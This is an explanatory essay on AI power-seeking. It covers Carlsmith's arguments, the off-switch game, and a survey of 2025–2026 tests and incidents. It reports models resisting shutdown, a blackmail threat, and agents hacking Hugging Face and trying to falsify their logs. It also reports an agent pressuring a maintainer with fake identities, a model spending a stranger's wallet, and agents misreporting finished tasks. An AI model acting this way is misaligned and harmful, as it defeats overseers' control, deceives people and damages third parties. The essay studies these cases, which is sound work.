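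If an AI became capable enough to be almost sure of taking over, the risk of failure would no longer deter it. Whether it tried would then depend on how averse it was to the methods and how satisfied it was with what it had. Carlsmith is mostly concerned with AIs of intermediate capability, for which taking over would be difficult and risky.

### How many goals lead to seeking power

The instrumental convergence thesis covers a "wide range" of goals, and some philosophers have asked how wide it is. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an AI's desires are picked at random and uses decision theory to work out what it would tend to do. He finds that it would tend to keep its desires unchanged, leave less to chance and prefer options that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring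 resources. He thinks these results only weakly support the prediction of a catastrophe.

Suppose an AI must choose between two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a later choice among three. If the AI ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite will be behind the second door three times out of four, so it will usually choose that door. But it will choose the door with fewer options a quarter of the time, and even when it prefers more options, that preference is much weaker than wanting control over humanity.

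David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the best-known mathematical results in this area do not establish that AIs would be likely to seek power in a way that disempowers people.

Both criticisms weaken the claim that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, but they apply less to the AI that companies are trying to build. Developers do not pick goals at random, and they want systems that keep working towards results that take months or years. Continued operation, money and access to computers would clearly help such a system. Carlsmith takes this reason for expecting ambitious AIs more seriously than the idea that they will become ambitious by accident. But he adds that a company has little commercial reason to want an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe, and that an AI could pursue a long-term result because somebody told it to,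 without valuing the result for its own sake.

Another common objection is that evolution gave people a desire to dominate one another, while engineers design AI and need not give it that desire. This is a fair answer to films in which robots come to hate their makers, but it does not answer the instrumental argument, which does not require the coffee robot to have an innate urge to survive.

### Familiar concepts are enough

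An AI could disregard humans or treat them as obstacles even if it thought entirely in human concepts. Carlsmith observes that the standard example of a dangerous AI, which turns everything into paperclips, has human-like motives in one sense, because it may want paperclips exactly as people understand them. Its motives are strange because it wants paperclips so much and wants nothing else.

In a text that Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) reprints, Bostrom suggests that an AI could be less human in its motives than "a green scaly space alien". The alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, and a social alien might even care about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. This could be true even of an AI that understood food and reputation as well as people do.

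An AI could even want exactly what people want and still come into conflict with them. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for why an AI would seek power applies about as strongly to one with perfect long-term values. If it could easily take control and believed it would manage the future better than quarrelling, fallible humans, its values would give it a reason to do so. People would then have no say in the outcome, even if they liked it.

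Public debate follows the same pattern. *Why They Disagree* used language models to extract chains of reasoning, each consisting of a conclusion and the premises behind it, from what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk it found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. These are some of the arguments it found about whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it:

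| Argument | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence would have goals with no place for humans | 14 | 12 |
| A gap in intelligence would make AI uncontrollable | 6 | 4 |
| Alien minds would escape human understanding | 5 | 4 |
| AI lacks the evolved drives that would make it a threat | 6 | 5 |
| Real intelligence would not pursue one catastrophic goal | 4 | 4 |
| An indifferent or curious AI would leave people alone or protect them | 3 | 3 |

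Only the argument about alien minds depends on the AI thinking in ways people cannot follow. Disregard and conflict cannot be counted separately in the study because the most common argument combines them. In that argument, an AI has goals that leave no room for people, tries to preserve itself and acquire resources, and ends up competing with humanity or displacing it.

Three speakers thought an AI's indifference would protect people. They may be picturing an AI that loses interest in people and goes elsewhere, while the pessimists picture one that stays and uses the same resources as people. This fits the study's broader finding that about two thirds of the two sides' basic disagreements on existential risk were about causes and forecasts, and 11 per cent were about values.

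The counts depend on who appeared on one podcast and what they chose to say, so they are a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

### When an AI would let people switch it off

The off-switch game most clearly links a widening gap to an AI that treats people as obstacles. Unlike the AIs in the arguments above, the robot in this game has the sole goal of doing what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, bypassing her, or it can propose the action and let her decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

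Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to a human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4, or 2, on average. If the robot instead defers to the human, and she always decides correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, on average. The robot gains from having an off switch because she uses it only when the action would have hurt her.

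Now suppose she decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

| Chance that the human errs (e) | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

When the human's error rate, e, is above 0.4, the robot does better by not deferring to her. At 0.5 her decisions contain no information, so whether she switches the robot off is random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach.

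The robot's own confidence matters just as much. If it were 95 per cent sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 9 and deferring would be worth 9.5 − 10e, so it would stop deferring once e passed 0.05. In this example, the robot should defer only while the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A more capable AI would usually be more confident, and the human would find its proposals harder to judge. Both changes make deferring less attractive, even though the AI's only goal is still to do what is good for her.

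Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version of the first result. They define the robot's incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here U is what the action is worth to the human, π(U) is the chance that she allows it, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If she always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive when the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. In the example with a fallible human, Δ is 4 − 10e.

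They also study a human who makes mistakes, but they assume that she errs mostly when little is at stake. That assumption fits ordinary carelessness, because people take more care over important decisions, but it fits a conceptual gap less well. If a person cannot tell what a proposed action would do, she is no more likely to judge it correctly because it is important. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the game as one in which the human knows what the action is worth and only the robot is uncertain.

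A gap in capability can also raise e, because a person who has a minute to check a day's work will miss things. More time or more reviewers would lower e again, but they would help much less if the person lacked the concepts needed to judge the action. She could still judge the parts of the proposal she understood, such as a drug's side effects, and an AI could sensibly defer to her about those. Her answer would be reliable only if the AI had told her about every effect she would care about.

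One possible solution is to make the AI less sure of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI makes worse choices when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. The AI could also disable its off switch, learn what people want in some other way, and then decide for itself. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that scans somebody's brain to find out what they value. The scan would make the AI less uncertain, but the person would not have agreed to it, and the AI would then have less reason to listen to them.

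The game does not cover an AI with an unrelated goal. An AI that maximizes paperclips has no reason to defer to people, however good their judgement is, because they are not judging what makes the most paperclips. A rise in e therefore gives it no extra motive for conflict. The gap matters most for an AI that is trying to help. A hospital's AI might conclude that the ward manager keeps blocking transfers that would save lives, and start arranging them without telling her. It would be treating her as an obstacle for her patients' sake, and it might be right about the transfers.

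### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs trained by current methods will have strange motives, but he does not think this alone dooms people. He is also not sure the motives will be that strange. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in their training, whereas early humans had no concept of reproductive fitness that evolution could attach their desires to. Understanding a concept does not make an AI care about it, but it makes the concept available as a motive.

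Carlsmith's main reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares set the wrong standard. If people built an AI to run the universe by its own values, with nobody able to correct it, even a small error in those values might be disastrous. But Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks such AIs could tolerate larger errors as long as they behave safely on the inputs they actually receive, especially those that give them a real opportunity to do serious harm.

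To explain this, he imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI might still be honest whenever it mattered. Two people can disagree about whether a surprise party involves lying and still both be trustworthy witnesses in court. Similarly, image classifiers can mislabel a picture after small changes that would not fool a person, yet they still recognise most new photographs of cats.

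The comparison works best if the AI uses its concept as a filter, as an honest person does when they rule out lies and then choose among the remaining options for other reasons, without trying to perform the most honest act possible. A filter can work with a less exact concept, just as recognising a cat in a new photograph requires a less exact concept than designing the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith says that critics have argued that slightly wrong values lead to terrible outcomes when an AI pursues them to the limit, but that nobody has given a similar argument that a slightly wrong filter leads to a seizure of power.

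A filter based on schmonesty, the AI's slightly different version of honesty, would be less reliable if the AI was also trying hard to achieve something. Suppose it is considering 1,000 plans for making money, and ten of them are dishonest but pass the test of schmonesty. If it picked at random, it would choose a dishonest plan only 1 per cent of the time. But if lying was profitable, those ten plans might make the most money, and an AI that searched for the best plan would then choose one of them every time. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. It affects human concepts too, because an AI with a perfect concept of honesty could look for a harmful plan that involved no lies.

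Carlsmith concedes that unfamiliar motives make safety harder to achieve. People would find it harder to predict how "schmonesty", an AI's unfamiliar counterpart to honesty, applied to a new case than how honesty did, and harder to rule out that the AI was only pretending to be aligned during testing. A concept that had worked well could also stop working if the AI changed its picture of the world. In his example, an AI defines "lying" in something like the terms of Newtonian mechanics. If it later switched to something like quantum mechanics, it might find that nothing quite counts as a lie.

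Carlsmith sees evidence for cautious hope in the misbehaviour researchers had observed by November 2025, which mostly served goals people could recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown. He knew of no AI that had reasoned that it was an alien, that it wanted a world humans would find worthless, and that it should therefore scheme to take over. A reader replied under the essay that this proves little, because an AI that cared only about reward would behave well for as long as it could not escape its controls, so its good behaviour would not reveal what it would do once it could escape.

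The reply is strongest if the AI becomes able to escape just as it becomes much more intelligent, because nobody would have tested the smarter version. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to make AIs more capable only where they have no opportunity to do catastrophic harm, then test each new version thoroughly before giving it more freedom. This would help with motives that show up in tests, but less with an AI that behaved well because it recognised the tests.

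Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, still calls relying on powerful AIs with strange motives extremely scary. He hopes that AIs of intermediate capability will follow instructions about as reliably as 2025 models did. People could then use these intermediate AIs to find a way to build superintelligence that does not depend on motives nobody understands.

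## Tests and incidents: how AI agents have treated people in their way

Carlsmith hoped later systems would match the 2025 models, which usually followed instructions. But in a staged test, some of those models kept working after researchers warned them that they were about to be switched off. In such tests, researchers put a person or a rule between a model and its task and watch what it does. By the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools and act over many steps) were also getting around people and rules outside staged tests.

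### Blackmail and shutdown

The best-known staged test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). As Thorstad describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

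The scenario was contrived. The emails supplied both a deadline and a secret, so a model trained on many thrillers may simply have continued the story as a thriller would. If so, the result is weak evidence of how often a model in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone. It is less reassuring about what would happen if the situation did arise, because the threat would harm a real supervisor just as much even if the model was playing a part.

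Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a simpler test, in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

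These models had a task and a shutdown warning, but no instruction about which mattered more, so working around the shutdown to finish the task might have been reasonable. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5's rate of resisting shutdown fell to 0 and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4's fell only to 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction explained that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task. It dropped to 2 per cent only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

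A team at Google DeepMind removed more of the ambiguity by telling three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the models stopped resisting. They also didn't resist when the team told them the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted harder on hearing that, so these models seem to have resisted earlier to protect the task.

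Thorstad doubts that such results support a fear of catastrophe, because an extra maths problem would have hurt nobody and the stubborn resistance came largely from one model out of thirteen. He also questions the theory behind the fear. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved, under several assumptions, that an agent will try to stop people pressing its off button if it prefers what will happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about having interfered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something he has picked up on a walk but drops it when asked. If a request can change what an AI prefers in the same way, an AI could want to finish its task and still stop when told to.

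Grok 4 did not stop when told to, at least until the wording became extreme. People rarely write instructions that carefully, so a model should also behave well when instructions are a little vague. Newer models have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are best read as a record of 2025.

### A wrong goal or a hot mess

Both arguments about disregard and conflict picture an AI that pursues one thing steadily. AIs might instead fail in a muddle, doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common. They had models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

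error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right result, and variance measures how much the attempts differ. Suppose an AI should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. The error is all bias if it always chooses 23, and all variance if it chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, because the average is then right. If it alternates between 21 and 25, the bias is 3, so bias² is 9, and the variance is 4, which is 4/13 of the total error, or about 31 per cent. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence.

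The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Because harder questions may lead to longer reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but noticeably more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

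Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable goal. Such accidents can still kill people, but a muddled AI would have difficulty treating people as obstacles, because that requires keeping to a plan while they resist it.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a live study from the same winter, is consistent with this. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to trip up six agents that had their own email accounts and computers. The agents rarely took the initiative. Their usual fault was to obey people who had no authority over them, but they also reported tasks as finished when they weren't. One agent, trying to keep a secret, disabled its own email program without checking that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues trace such failures to misjudgements of intent,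 authority and proportionality, which are all human concepts.

The hot mess finding is only partly reassuring. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers. They warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate, because a more capable model gets better at whatever its training rewards.

Their measure also compares separate attempts, so it can classify a failure as incoherent even when the agent was determined. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth spends three days wearing down somebody in its way. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, the average is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Variance makes up 90 per cent of the error, even though the agent pursued the same aim throughout the tenth run.

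### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

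The trouble began with tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into by the route the instructions require. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out the answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had used the wrong route. They broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

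People hardly figure in this reasoning. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". One agent obtained login details for a cloud service and concluded that it was free to try them because the other agents had not forbidden it. It had apparently not considered the owner. This is closer to disregard than to conflict, since the agents did not have to overcome anyone at Hugging Face personally.

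The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In every case METR saw, their stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

They were not especially attached to their own survival, either. Many ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. One hesitated because it still had a very large budget left, but after the others pressed it, it decided, "Sacrifice rational." The agents seem to have treated staying in operation as an instrumental goal, to be given up once it no longer served the purpose.

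Pachocki says the agents refrained from manipulating people but ignored other limits that went with the values OpenAI had taught them. He gives this as an example of training's uneven coverage. If he is right, an agent might treat a person considerately in conversation but ignore her interests when she appears only as the owner of an account.

METR's conclusions about the agents' motives rely partly on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they left much of the reading to Sol. METR reports that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but cannot rule them out. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry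 and could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions.

Even so, the investigators could explain much of the agents' language. The messages were strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense to an outsider, but the terms the investigators explain stand for ordinary ideas. An agent that called itself "poisoned", for instance, meant that it had already seen an answer it was not supposed to have and might be disqualified for it. The investigators remained unsure about parts of some passages. In a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, one investigator thought they had reached a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the reasoning on several important topics, but expected such work to get harder.

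### A maintainer under pressure

An agent in a British test later that month did manipulate people. AISI gave seven models a cyber security challenge over 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

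In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. One of the project's maintainers had to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers and used several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also wrote to other people to persuade them, or their AI tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused to accept the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

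This is the clearest case so far of an AI treating a person as an obstacle. The agent had nothing to gain from the maintainer except approval, and it tried to get that by deceit. Inventing supporters also took a fair understanding of people, because the agent had to know that reviewers can be swayed by what others seem to think.

AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules, much as the impossible tasks had in OpenAI's test. In other runs, it broke the rules even though it had what it needed to succeed within them. AISI had not told the agent not to deceive people, because it did not think a model with alignment training needed that instruction.

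The incident partly answers the complaint that staged tests are contrived, because the maintainer was a real person. However, the agent may have believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, and AISI describes the evidence on this as mixed. That mistake would show poor judgement. It would be worse if the agent knew the maintainer was real, though the maintainer would have had to deal with the same messages either way.

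Based on the counts, Mythos 5 appears to have gone out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, and Sol in one of 35. These rates are unreliable. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts an earlier one left behind, so the runs were not independent.

### Excuses in the reasoning

Four more incidents, all from June, came to light in October. OpenAI had discovered three of them only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, which draws on reporting by Fortune. In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission. It decided that it could use the details because it had found them in public, that the money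 might be stolen anyway and that the owner had presumably abandoned it. After paying, it questioned again whether this had been ethical.

In another case, a government website refused an internal OpenAI model's request for hospital data, and the model kept trying until it found a way in. It too questioned the ethics of its actions at several points but continued. Another AI then graded its work, accepted some of the answers and did not consistently flag how the model had obtained them.

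The wallet's owner did appear in the first model's reasoning, as somebody whose claim had to be explained away. Pachocki, who warned that training could distort a model's reasoning in this way, thinks that incidents involving another company's model probably showed it. The wallet case looks like an example from OpenAI itself. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Financiarul, suggests a cause: when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheat, and training makes the same methods more likely next time. That would be the bias from a badly chosen reward that Hägele and colleagues warned about.

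Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations its models might have affected, though a notification does not mean that anyone was harmed. It also reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had acknowledged unauthorised access by their models, which they blamed on badly configured tests. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia and submitted a federal form against instructions. The tip alone doesn't show whether an agent was confused or expected to gain something by sending it.

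### What a better score can show

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards customers get, and that Astra never did. Like the earlier test with warnings, this one measures what a model does, so it matters less that Astra's reasoning is harder to read.

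If the result holds up, the newer, more capable model behaves much better in the area that went wrong in July. In Palisade's test, the most capable models were the ones that resisted, so more capable models do not consistently behave better or worse. Training that targets a fault can apparently outweigh the effect of greater ability.

But OpenAI ran the test itself and designed it around a fault it already knew about. In the test with warnings, Astra still sometimes tried to get round them. TNW reported the opposite result from AISI's simulations in September, in which Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, attacked targets outside its task more often than Sol did.

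Whether a model scores zero also depends on how many times the researchers tested it. A model that went out of bounds in 3 per cent of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of scoring zero over 100 runs. In July OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, 20 out of 20,000 agents would fail, and a single agent set up the main message board that the attackers used.

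### Motives that people can recognise

Where investigators have found a reason for what an agent did, it is one that a person might have had. The agents were trying to finish the maths, pass the test or help their colleagues, or they talked themselves into using money that seemed to be available. When an off switch, a maintainer's judgement or a website's refusal blocked an agent's task, the agent looked for a way around it. These cases therefore support the worry that agents will work around people in their way much better than the worry that nobody will be able to understand how agents think. They also show some disregard for people. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, gave more thought to one another's rules than to the people whose systems they were using.

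This record would probably look much the same if a few agents had acted for reasons beyond human understanding. Investigators report the motives they can recognize. An agent with a motive they could not understand would seem to act at random, and they might blame a malfunction. They might also settle on a familiar motive that fits most of what the agent did and overlook the rest, particularly if another AI had written the summary.

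One way to test a supposed motive is to remove it and see whether the behaviour stops. DeepMind's team did roughly that when it clarified the shutdown instructions. All the resistance disappeared, which should not have happened if the models had been resisting for some hidden reason. A similar test in the Hugging Face case would be to convince the same agents that no scorer would read their records, then run them again and see whether they still attacked. METR could not try this because it had no access to the research model behind most of the agents, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.
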